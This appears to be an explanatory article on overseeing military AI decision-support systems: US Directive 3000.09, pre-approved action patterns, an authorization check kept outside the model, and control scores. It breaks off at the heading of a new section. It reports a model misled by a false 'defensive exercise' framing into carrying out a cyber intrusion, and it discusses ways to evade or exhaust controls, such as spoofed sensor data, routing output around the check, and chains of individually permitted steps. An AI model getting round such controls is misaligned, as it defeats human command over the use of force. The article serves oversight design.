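# Oversight design for human-commanded military AI decision-support systems

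## Military decision-support AI and the rules that apply to it

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives commanders and their staff assessments, target nominations or proposed courses of action. It does not itself apply force, and a person decides whether to act on its output. Older systems applied rules that programmers wrote, while recent ones use machine learning and large language models, which can combine many kinds of data. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) cite reports that Israel has used these systems in Gaza and that both sides have used them in the Russia–Ukraine war. American forces used them in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

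Decision-support software is hard to oversee because most rules on military autonomy apply to weapons. A program that produces a list is not usually considered a weapon, even if it lists people to attack. One proposal would limit such systems to functions that specialists have approved beforehand, keep them under a commander's control, and have a central body check compliance. Whether that could work depends a good deal on what the software does with sensor data before the commander sees the results.

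### One target, from sensor to decision

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which intelligence analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in their area. The system combines intercepted communications between enemy commanders, satellite images that reveal concealed vehicles at one site, and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. It then produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the harm an attack would do to civilians and civilian buildings.

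A targeting analyst picks a target near the top of the list and requests strike options. The system pairs the available aircraft or other platforms with suitable munitions and looks for combinations that keep the risk to civilians and friendly troops low. New intelligence then indicates that the target is preparing to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only platforms and munitions already on station. The system returns a revised option with a new collateral damage estimate and a warning that the available munition has a larger blast radius. The targeting officer, the legal adviser (in US forces, a judge advocate) and the commander weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians, and the commander makes the decision.

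By then the software has already removed most of the alternatives. If it fails to connect the intercept with the satellite image, the site never becomes a candidate and nobody at the headquarters learns that it could have been one. The ranking determines which candidates the analyst reads first and, on a busy night, which ones the analyst reads at all. The strike options include some weapons and leave out others, and a plan to wait until the vehicles reach open ground may never appear unless somebody asks for it. The collateral damage estimate, which the lawyer relies on when giving advice, comes from the same system that proposed the strike.

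Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Their case is hypothetical, and the technical failures they list come from experiments with advanced AI models, not from battlefield records. Staffs have also always filtered what reaches a commander, and an intelligence officer who drops a report narrows the picture just as a ranking algorithm does. But the commander can ask that officer what else was considered, whereas with software the commander can find out only if someone built it to keep the discarded candidates and the reasons for discarding them. Volume and speed make the question harder to ask, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

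### How decision support differs from an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. It need not contain any AI; some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with AI decision-support systems along a four-phase targeting cycle, in which a force sets its goals, then identifies targets and chooses the means to attack them, then carries out the mission, and finally assesses the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the mission phase, while decision-support systems are used across nearly the whole cycle to build target lists, help choose munitions, track a chosen target and estimate the damage afterwards. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system, for example, reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a person they have already marked as a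 target arrives at a given place. The exception is the setting of overall goals, where Blanchard and Bruun consider the use of AI still more aspiration than reality.

An autonomous weapon can also be distinguished from a decision-support system because it executes a targeting decision rather than facilitating one. People who use an autonomous weapon decide in general and in advance, for instance that it may attack a certain type of vehicle, and the machine later applies that decision to a particular object. With decision support, the user decides about the particular object.

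If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. The same error in a decision-support system produces a false entry on a screen, which leads to harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The safeguards therefore differ. For autonomous weapons, designers and commanders set limits before launch on target types, area and duration, and operators may be able to stop the weapon in flight. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun argue that mitigation has to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

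A single system can fall into more than one category, depending on its configuration, the orders in force and how commanders use it. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. An oversight scheme that examined only the AI model would miss such differences in use. For example, a headquarters could turn an advisory system into something close to a weapon by connecting its output to a launcher.

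### Command and legal terms

Command authority is the power to give orders to a force and responsibility for what the force does. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which that authority runs. An AI system cannot be part of that succession. Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom a unit may use force. They can be stricter than the law, and they can change during an operation.

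The legal rule of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the two, so someone has to judge each attack individually. Lawyers review a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, before a force adopts it, and legal advisers review planned strikes as they come up. Decision-support software does not fit neatly into the first kind of review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to resolve this by making legal review of such software mandatory.

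A human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene. Both terms describe how a force operates a system, and a force may operate it more cautiously than its engineering requires. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort.

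### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The principal US policy on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the original in November 2012, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) recounts, and the department reissued it in January 2023. (The department, or the Pentagon for short, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

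The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, from design and purchase through testing to use in the field. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Designers must build each weapon so that its commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Nobody has defined that standard precisely, and the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level varies with the setting.

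Other, more concrete parts require weapons to undergo realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Weapons must also complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or get further input from the operator. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures can require a weapon to repeat the whole process. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt from this senior review.

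No part of the directive covers decision support. Its list of exclusions ends with autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and it separately excludes unarmed platforms. Under that wording, whether the directive applies to a piece of software depends largely on where the software runs. The directive covers target-recognition code aboard an armed drone because the code is part of a weapon system, but it does not cover nearly identical code running on a server at headquarters, even though that code may influence far more attacks.

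Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the directive's limit to a presumption, which they think mistaken, that software which shapes the use of force without carrying it out leaves human judgement intact. The presumption has some merit, since a person still has to decide, and a directive that covered every program involved in an attack would include maps and weather forecasts. But it is much weaker for a system that chooses the target, drafts the strike plan and supplies the civilian-harm estimate people will use to judge that plan. Readers of the directive also do not fully agree on what it covers. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report, describes the use and testing of such AI as outside the directive, whereas Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International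 Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, would remove the doubt by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

The directive may be changing. NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum does not mention decision-support systems by name, but it orders a separate policy, due by the same deadline, on the governance of AI in national security systems generally. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the secretary in a letter, among other things, how the new version would prevent friendly fire resulting from decision-support systems' targeting recommendations. In mid-August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still carried the January 2023 edition. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is not clear whether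 the Pentagon met it. Congress has its own draft provisions, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved some of them.

### An oversight design in four parts

This oversight design would apply to decision-support systems whether or not anyone calls them weapons. No armed force has said publicly that it uses the whole design, though parts of it resemble existing military practice.

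Each system works for an identified commander, who can narrow what it does or switch it off, and who retains the decision to use force. Within that commander's authority, the system may take only actions covered by an approved action pattern. An action pattern is a written description of one thing the system may do, with the conditions, limits and human authority it requires. If no pattern covers an action, the system may not take it, even if it seems sensible at the time.

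Each pattern must pass a specialist audit by lawyers, operators, engineers and testers before use. The lawyers would check whether the conditions are enough to keep the action lawful, and the testers would check whether the software meets those conditions when data are missing or an enemy is feeding it false signals. An audit would presumably lapse when the model or the mission changed substantially, as approvals for autonomous weapons do under Directive 3000.09. The last part is a central body outside the unit, which registers deployed systems, receives their records and checks that each has kept to its patterns.

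The design uses an authorization check to enforce the approved patterns from minute to minute. The check compares each proposed action with those patterns, then allows it, refers it to a human or blocks it. It runs outside the AI model so that an error in the model's reasoning does not also disable the check.

Much of the thinking about rules for military decision-support AI comes from work on autonomous weapons, where limits fixed in advance are familiar. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that policy on decision support build on that experience, but they warn that the software raises its own problems. A limit on what a program may recommend is harder to write down than a limit on where a missile may fly.

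"Action" therefore needs a broad definition that covers recommendations and sensor taskings as well as strikes. A decision-support system by definition does not strike anything, so a scheme that counted only strikes would leave nothing to check. Recommendations and sensor taskings also determine what a commander knows when making a decision.

In a fictional example, a brigade holds ground outside a town. Its headquarters uses a system that can re-task a surveillance drone, nominate a target and draft a strike option, but has no connection to the guns. The system detects radio signals from a farm and moves the drone away from a road to look. It finds two vehicles under netting, nominates them as a rocket launcher and its supply truck, and drafts an artillery strike for the commander. Only the last step explicitly concerns force, but moving the drone, which seemed the most harmless step, may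 matter most if a column of refugees is coming down the road it left. Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, neither the unarmed drone nor the headquarters software would count as a weapon system.

Under the four-part design, each of the three actions would have its own pattern. The system could move the drone by itself within the brigade's area, with an operator on the loop, unless the drone was protecting friendly troops. It could nominate a vehicle only when two independent sources agreed, and only to the targeting officer. It could draft a strike using weapons the commander had released for the purpose, but the draft could not proceed without legal advice and the commander's approval. These conditions are invented, and a real brigade's list would be longer and more contested.

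People who agree that a headquarters using decision-support AI needs oversight still disagree about who should provide it and how much is needed. Some want specialists to examine and approve the system's permitted actions before the fighting begins, so that it can do nothing else. Others would rely on the commander's judgement at each decision, because the circumstances that determine whether an attack is lawful or wise are often known only on the spot. There is also a case for having a central body monitor every deployed system, since a single brigade cannot tell whether a bad result was chance or a fault that many units share. Some would keep oversight light so that forces can act fast, because an enemy will not wait for reviews to finish.

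## First view: approve the permitted actions in advance

The main argument for advance approval is that it gives people more time to decide. Lawyers, engineers and officers can spend weeks deciding when software may nominate a vehicle as a target, and can test and revise their answer, while the duty officer in a brigade headquarters may have a minute. Supporters of this view therefore want to settle as much as possible in advance.

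### Why decide before the fighting

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, Michael Santoro imagines a soldier who sees a white van and knows little except that intelligence has linked a white van to a threat. The soldier must judge the van by its movements, its timing, its distance from known threats and anything unusual for the area. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model could in principle use them too, contrary to the standard view that nobody can write such judgement down as rules. If they are not, he says, the soldier is acting on intuition, which stress and fatigue distort. He responds similarly to the objection that combat is too varied for any model, arguing that if a model trained on extensive operational data could not handle a situation, one person under pressure probably could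 not either.

Santoro next discusses the trade-off between missing a real threat and mistaking a harmless vehicle for one. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers run the brigade's software on old footage containing 20 rocket launchers and several hundred civilian lorries. With a low confidence threshold, the software finds 18 launchers but also nominates 40 lorries. With a high threshold, it finds 12 and nominates 5 lorries. Somebody has to choose between these settings, but an officer who sees one nomination at a time cannot tell that there is a choice. Santoro thinks the choice should be made in doctrine, in rules of engagement and by political leaders, because operators in a hurry would each choose differently.

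During operations, people would mainly monitor the whole system for signs of drift or failure, rather than serve as the main safeguard on each decision. Responsibility for a bad strike would extend to those who designed, bought and tested the system. Military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply the same distinctions to these people.

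This argument is weakest when the operator has information the system lacks. Santoro has in mind an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", but headquarters staff often have more. A liaison officer may have heard by telephone that a clinic moved into the farm last night. The argument also supports carefully chosen thresholds more directly than it supports a closed list of permitted actions, and Santoro offers no trial results for either.

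Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, they argue that final approval of a strike comes too late, because the software may already have narrowed the commander's choice. But requiring approval for every intermediate step would lose the speed that makes the software attractive. They therefore propose building the commander's intent into the software before it runs, as constraints on what it may do and weights that set how much each aim matters.

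Annett and Giordano call this Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, and borrow from signal processing to describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f). Low frequencies represent what changes slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), preserves the slow part and dampens or amplifies the fast part according to the mission and the acceptable risk. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives the resulting behaviour, S(f). In the brigade, one setting might let the software send the drone after every new radio signal, while a more cautious one would keep the drone over its assigned road unless a signal was very strong.

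This seems hard for an auditor to test. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision to nominate a farm, and they use S(f) for supervisory constraints in their figure but for resulting behaviour in their text. They are still developing the mathematics with fuzzy logic, which allows degrees between yes and no. Dampening an action with a weight also only makes it rarer, whereas leaving it off an approved list rules it out. A lawyer can check a prohibition far more easily than a weight.

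*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes something much closer to an approved list. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would state in advance what an autonomous system may do when no person could properly follow it, because it acted too fast, it acted so slowly that attention lapsed, or too many systems were acting at once.

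The commander would prepare the directive with legal advisers, engineers, operators and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They would run the system through many scenarios at a pace people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence and speeding up a long undersea patrol. From the results they would set the conditions for each action and the sequences the system may carry out. Devitt lists nine things a directive might contain:

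- a description of the system
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the missions and parameters the directive authorises
- the legal framework
- the commander's goals, values and risk preferences
- who is responsible for what
- safety procedures
- what to do with a damaged platform
- the records to keep for later review

The commander who signs needs to know the system in detail. More senior commanders need to understand its main decision points, and Devitt suggests the higher commander should accept ultimate responsibility for using it.

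The medical comparison also implies that an approval means little unless the person giving it is well informed. A care directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and had sustained conversations with experts. By the same reasoning, a commander who signs after seeing only part of the facts has not really made the decision, and Devitt doubts that such a commander could be morally responsible for the outcome.

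Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind, and that its makers can restrict it to a few functions that people are able to plan for. This addresses changes of mind but not changes in circumstances, which are the bigger worry in war. She also writes mainly about systems out of contact with their commanders. A headquarters system is usually in contact, so it is less important to decide everything beforehand, although the same method of preparation would work just as well.

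Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) support only part of this view in their chapter *Meaningful Human Command*. They want commanders to set intent, constraints and acceptable risk for capable machines instead of managing each act. But their model is mission command, in which a leader says what to achieve and trusts subordinates to work out how. A system confined to approved patterns doesn't have that freedom. People can therefore agree that commanders should give their guidance early and still disagree about whether it should be a closed list.

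### What an action pattern contains

An action pattern needs at least six fields. The trigger is the event that allows the system to propose the action. The preconditions are facts that must be true, each with a checkable source. The permitted output states exactly what the system may produce and who receives it. The area and time limits set where and when the action is allowed, and the required authority identifies who must approve it, if anyone. The expiry is the date or event that ends the permission.

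The table applies this format to the fictional brigade, whose system has no connection to the guns. All the numbers are invented.

| Field | Move the surveillance drone | Draft an artillery strike | Send a fire order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A sensor detects radio signals that no friendly unit can explain | The targeting officer accepts a nominated target | Any |
| Preconditions | The drone is not protecting friendly troops and has enough fuel to return | Two independent sources have identified the target in the past 30 minutes; the commander has released the weapon for this purpose | None is sufficient |
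| Permitted output | A new flight path, visible to the drone operator | A draft with its civilian-harm estimate, its sources and at least one alternative, including waiting | None; the check blocks the message and alerts the commander |
| Area and time limits | The brigade's area; 20 minutes away from the assigned task | The brigade's area; the draft lapses after 15 minutes | Everywhere, at all times |
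| Required authority | None beforehand; the operator can recall the drone | Legal advice, then the commander's approval | Nobody in the brigade can give it |
| Expiry | 30 days, or a change of AI model | 7 days, or a change of model, weapons or rules of engagement | None |

The system may carry out the drone pattern on its own. It may also write the strike draft, but the draft has no effect until the commander approves it. The pattern for fire orders explicitly prohibits them, even though the design already blocks anything that no pattern covers. A commander who needs an unlisted action can ask the specialists for a new pattern, and the prohibition removes that option for fire orders. The prohibition also matters if somebody later connects the software to the guns. Any attempt to send a fire order would be a strong sign that the model was malfunctioning or under attack.

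Other designs set the same limit. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) requires that a model's output can never directly trigger the use of force. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at a Brazilian aeronautics institute, would require a human to approve every recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems.

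Braga and colleagues also vary the system's freedom by the kind of work. In administration, it could gather logistics and maintenance data fairly freely but could only produce reports. In strategic work, it could analyse, but general officers and the defence ministry would make the decisions. At the operational level, it could propose courses of action to the theatre commander. Close to the fighting, it could use live sensor data, but only to issue alerts and suggestions. A pattern's authority field could follow the same scale. Both designs are still only proposals, and Braga and colleagues say that validating theirs would require a prototype and a simulated exercise.

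### What the specialists audit

Each specialist would look for a different kind of fault in the strike pattern. Lawyers would ask whether a commander who received such a draft would have what the law requires for a decision, though it is disputed whether any written conditions can capture that. Operators would ask whether the staff could work with the pattern at night and under fire. If a legal adviser usually needs 20 minutes, a draft that lapses after 15 will usually expire before the review is finished. Engineers would trace each precondition to its data, because two sources that look independent may both depend on the same drone video. Testers would check that the software stayed within the pattern when data was missing or false.

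*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes tests that would suit this last job. In one, military operators write typical instructions and record precisely what they mean by each. A separate team then surrounds the instructions with false intelligence or faked sensor data, and evaluators compare the system's interpretations with what the operators meant. They rate the difference for each instruction as a distance from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The Interpretive Alignment Score is 1 minus the average distance, and the agency buying the system decides what score it must reach.

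Averaging can hide a serious error. A system that interprets nine instructions perfectly and misinterprets a tenth by a distance of 0.5 scores 0.95, even if the tenth is the order to abort. Auditors would need to see the worst result as well as the average.

Sahoo's other main test measures how fully the system obeys corrections. The score is the change in behaviour that a correction produced, divided by the change the operator intended. A system must score at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones. A headquarters might reasonably want a higher threshold for moderate corrections.

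Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely settled once a force has fielded a system, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. For instance, if the software cannot show where a collateral damage estimate came from, no later audit can make the estimate easy to check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal architecture for autonomous systems, would tie each weapons review to a registered state of the model, so that approval would not automatically extend to a software update.

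Directive 3000.09 offers one reference point for how sure the auditors should be, although it covers weapons and not headquarters software. In an annotated edition for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), Paul Scharre notes that testing and training once had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, whereas the 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. He calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no test programme can cover everything. Scharre had argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) that nobody can map every way a complex system might interact with its operators and surroundings, especially when an enemy is looking for flaws.

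### How a commander activates or narrows a pattern

An approved pattern goes into a library and has no effect until a commander activates it for a mission. The brigade commander might activate the drone pattern but confine it to the north bank of a river, cut the time a drone may spend away from its assigned task to 10 minutes, and leave strike drafting off until the legal adviser arrives. Commanders can narrow a pattern as much as they like, but they must go back to the specialists to widen one, because nobody has audited a longer flight or a new weapon.

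*Law at the Speed of AI* describes one way to approve actions in advance. Rules of engagement, targeting directives, the commander's intent and the mission plan would become clauses that software can apply, after a legal officer had reviewed them. The system would record the officer who approved the plan as the person who set its scope. For some classes of engagement, several designated officers would each have to give permission through separate controls, so that one person's mistake could not release a weapon. A commander could revoke the authority for a mission, but a drone that had lost its link would not receive the order until the link returned.

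Commanders already approve some of their subordinates' actions in advance. *Battle Orders*, a set of US Navy training slides for ship captains, advises them to write down how much latitude the officer directing the fight has in releasing weapons. It also recommends pre-planned responses for moments when a ship must move quickly from peace to combat.

The crew also needs to see which permissions are active. CNAS recounts that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence battery detected an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" as a preparation, but either did not know or had forgotten that it was in auto-fire mode. In that mode, making the battery ready allowed it to engage, and it launched a missile that killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18C. Auto-fire was an established mode and the battery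 behaved as designed, so an audit of the mode alone might well have found nothing wrong. Staff at a headquarters with dozens of active patterns could easily make the same kind of mistake. They would need a display that showed them, before each change, what the system would then be free to do.

### How the authorization check works

In the brigade, the authorization check would handle each proposal in five steps:

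1. The model submits a proposal in a fixed format, for example to move the drone to the farm for 15 minutes because of unexplained radio signals. It has no means of sending the drone a command itself.
2. The check looks for an active pattern that covers the proposal. If there is none, it blocks the proposal.
3. It tests the preconditions. For the drone, it looks up the current task list and the fuel level.
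4. It compares the proposal with the area, the time limits and the expiry date, including any tighter limits the commander has set.
5. It sends the new flight path to the drone, refers the proposal to the person whose approval the pattern requires, or blocks it. It records the result in each case.

None of these steps requires a judgement about tactics, so the check can be much simpler than the model and therefore easier to test. Burak Oktenli, who studies authority in autonomous systems, argues for such a mechanism in another essay for the Modern War Institute. He says current policy requires human judgement but provides nothing to guarantee it before an action is complete. The mechanism he proposes has three properties.

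The check must sit outside the model. Oktenli's evidence is a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. Attackers linked to a state presented the work to a model as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of an intrusion against roughly 30 organisations. The model's own restraint failed because the attackers had given it a false account of the task. A separate check would depend only on whether the system is permitted to take the action, so that account would not affect the result. Oktenli would strengthen the check with hardware the model does not control.

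The system must also pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive. This is meant to prevent a machine from acting by default while a person is supposedly supervising, because anything it finishes before the person can react has happened without real authority. In the brigade, an unanswered strike draft would lapse. Critics of heavy oversight stress that inaction can also lead to deaths, for instance if the launcher fires first.

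Oktenli's remaining property is that the system's freedom to act depends on what is at stake. The system might reposition a sensor on its own, but it would need a person's explicit approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. It would also hand over to a person when trust in its data fell or when its proposed action did not match its own assessment. The operator would see only four possible outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold or abort.

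Wei and Shu add a reason that concerns suppliers rather than enemies. If the limits on a military system exist only inside a commercial model, the supplier can change them with an update or withdraw the model. They propose that the state own the layers that apply constraints, authorise actions and keep records, so that it could replace the model without losing its rules. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment.

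Putting the check outside the model protects it from persuasion, but not from false information. Suppose the strike pattern requires two independent sources. If the check relies on the model's report that there are two, it is only testing that report. Querying the sources directly would be better, but an enemy who places a decoy and a fake transmitter at the farm could still produce false readings from both. The check can therefore establish only that the conditions appear to hold according to the data it uses. It must also control every route out of the model, because a staff officer could otherwise bypass it by copying the model's suggestion into an ordinary email.

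### When harmless steps add up to harm

Oktenli warns that a series of permitted steps can produce a harm that no single step reveals. Each of his three properties is meant to address one of the problems he identifies. The property meant to address this problem, tying freedom to the stakes, does not really do so because actions are still judged one at a time.

In the brigade, the system might move the drone off the road four times in 90 minutes, for 20 minutes each time, to investigate real radio signals. Every move satisfies the pattern, but nobody watches the road for 80 of those minutes. The system then drafts a strike on the two vehicles at the farm. It bases its civilian-harm estimate on the latest footage of the road, which shows no one, but a column of refugees has since arrived. The commander sees a low estimate and a draft that has passed every check. The specialists could add a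 precondition about roads, but they would have to think of it first, and the next harmful sequence might involve something else.

Sahoo proposes giving each action an irreversibility score from 0, for something fully reversible such as reading a database, to 1, for something like transmitting a weapons release. The system adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a budget set by the commander, it must stop and request new authority. It must also show the commander its planned steps and how much of the budget they would use.

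The remaining budget feeds into what Sahoo calls the Control Quality Score, which has six components, each running from 0 to 1. The other five measure:

- whether the system interprets instructions as their authors meant them
- whether corrections change its behaviour
- how closely its beliefs match the operator's
- how recently it synchronised with the operator, meaning that it reported its state and the operator confirmed it
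- what share of a group of systems is still responding and behaving consistently

The overall score is the lowest of the six scores, so high scores cannot offset a low one. As the overall score falls, software outside the AI agent restricts the agent further.

The budget component is 1 minus the fraction of the budget spent, so spending 2.0 out of 5.0 gives 1 − 2.0/5.0 = 0.6. The synchronisation component is 1 minus the time since the last synchronisation divided by the longest allowed gap, so 24 minutes without a synchronisation, with a 60-minute limit, gives 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Below 0.6, the system may take only reversible actions and the rest of the budget freezes. The table shows what each level means for these two components if the others remain high.

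| Control Quality Score | What the system may do | Spent from a budget of 5.0 | Minutes since synchronisation, if the limit is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Operate normally | Less than 1.0 | Less than 12 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Continue under closer monitoring | 1.0 to 2.0 | 12 to 24 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | Take reversible actions only; budget frozen | More than 2.0, up to 3.0 | More than 24, up to 36 |
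| 0.2 to below 0.4 | Preserve itself; anything else needs explicit approval | More than 3.0, up to 4.0 | More than 36, up to 48 |
| Below 0.2 | Follow a preset safe behaviour | More than 4.0 | More than 48 |

A commander who sets a budget of 5.0 can therefore use only about 2.0 of it. Any spending past that point freezes the other 3.0, long before the total reaches the limit at which the system is supposed to ask for new authority. To make 5.0 usable, the commander would have to set the budget at 12.5. The dashboard also warns the commander only after the restrictions have taken effect. It sends an alert when the budget component falls below 0.3, after 3.5 has been spent, and when the synchronisation component falls below 0.5, after 30 minutes. These are probably calibration errors that new thresholds could fix, but they would badly surprise a commander who discovered them in combat.

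Sahoo illustrates the framework with a hypothetical scenario. Eight drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target, but one of them shifts only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from it, and five minutes after the first drop the score is 0.58. The drones lose permission to take irreversible actions. The commander resets that one drone's beliefs about the target, and by minute 45 the score has recovered to 0.86.

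The scenario shows the benefit of taking the minimum of the six components. At the low point their average is 0.78, which would have left the drones free to continue. Sahoo also claims that the score captured the combined effect of two failures, but a minimum cannot do that. The 0.58 came entirely from the gap between the drones' beliefs and the operator's, and it would have been the same if the corrections had worked perfectly. The budget component had dropped to 0.71, and spent budget does not return by itself, so the overall score could recover to 0.86 only if the commander had added to the budget, which the scenario does not mention.

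Whether this would have helped the refugees depends on how the specialists scored each drone move. Moving a drone is easy to reverse, so they might score each move at 0.05. Four moves would then use 0.2 of a budget of 5.0, and nothing would happen. If they scored each move at 0.5 because an unwatched road is a serious loss, four moves would use 2.0 and bring the system exactly to the freeze threshold. The running total catches a harmful sequence only if somebody has already recognised the harm each step could do, including what the system will fail to observe.

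Sahoo also recognises that an enemy could attack the controls by feeding the system false data, driving the score down until the system restricted itself and was out of the fight. He suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random within approved ranges. That would make them harder to exploit, but also harder for the crew to predict, and the Patriot operator's problem was that he or she did not anticipate what the system was about to do.

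### A working precedent in the Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy has used written rules of this kind for decades. Aegis, the combat system on many of its warships, has a radar that can track more than 100 targets. *AEGIS Weapon System* (U.S. Navy, 2021) describes the computerised command and decision element as the system's core. Crews program this element with "doctrine statements", if-then rules that govern how it responds to each object the radar detects.

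Montgomery, a naval officer, explains how Aegis's if-then statements work in *Trust in the Machine* (2019), a paper for the US Naval War College. The "if" part can refer to an object's position, course and speed, its identity, whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater, and its response to an electronic signal used to identify friendly forces. Before a deployment, the crew learns what threats to expect in the region and writes general and threat-specific statements. The crew should revise these when the ship moves to another region. If an object meets the conditions for a hostile missile, Aegis can calculate a firing solution, choose a weapon and fire without further human action.

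In practice, the Navy keeps a person between Aegis's automated response and firing. According to Montgomery, the doctrine statements include a break before engagement, and a Fire Inhibit Switch, which a person operates with a physical key, can disable the missile launchers. Aegis therefore has a trigger, preconditions, a permitted response, regional revision and a separate barrier to firing, which all resemble parts of the proposed design. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, refers more generally to a "doctrine management function" through which people can adjust and select a combat system's automated reactions.

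Aegis is a precedent for fixing rules beforehand but not for having independent specialists approve them, because in Montgomery's account the ship's own crew writes the statements. Its rules also use things that a radar can measure. It is far easier to tell whether an object is approaching at a certain speed than whether two vehicles under netting belong to an enemy artillery unit. Ships at sea also usually have few civilians nearby. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, from CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, considers the risk of collateral damage relatively low when a ship defends itself against missiles and torpedoes. In the U.S. Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre Humans Out of the Loop*, Scharre rejects the comparison between Aegis and unsupervised attack systems altogether. He says a fair equivalent would be to set an Aegis ship to fully automatic,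 point it at enemy territory and have the crew leave.

Some naval officers would rely on the rules more heavily. The Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Rules of engagement policies automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* proposes that a computer alone should check and enforce the rules of engagement in missile defence, with people able only to override it. Montgomery also worries that a ship under attack by supersonic missiles could be lost if it waits for human permission.

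Yet the operators Montgomery interviewed did not trust Aegis to engage by itself, partly because radar can report objects that are not there and partly because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interacted, even though crews like theirs had written them. An audit that examines patterns one at a time would also miss interactions between them. A library of 40 patterns contains 780 possible pairs, and the specialists would have to test at least the pairs likely to be active together. Any fault they missed would go to every unit that used the library, and all copies of the system could fail at once, whereas different officers, as CNAS observes, rarely make the same mistake in the same way.

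## Second view: rely on the commander's judgement at each decision

Specialists finish an action pattern before anyone knows which farm, vehicles or civilians it will apply to. Supporters of this view, many of them lawyers, therefore want an accountable person to judge each use of force as it arises. Most accept that software can help, but they worry that a commander may approve a strike without making the judgement the law requires.

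### The reasonable commander standard

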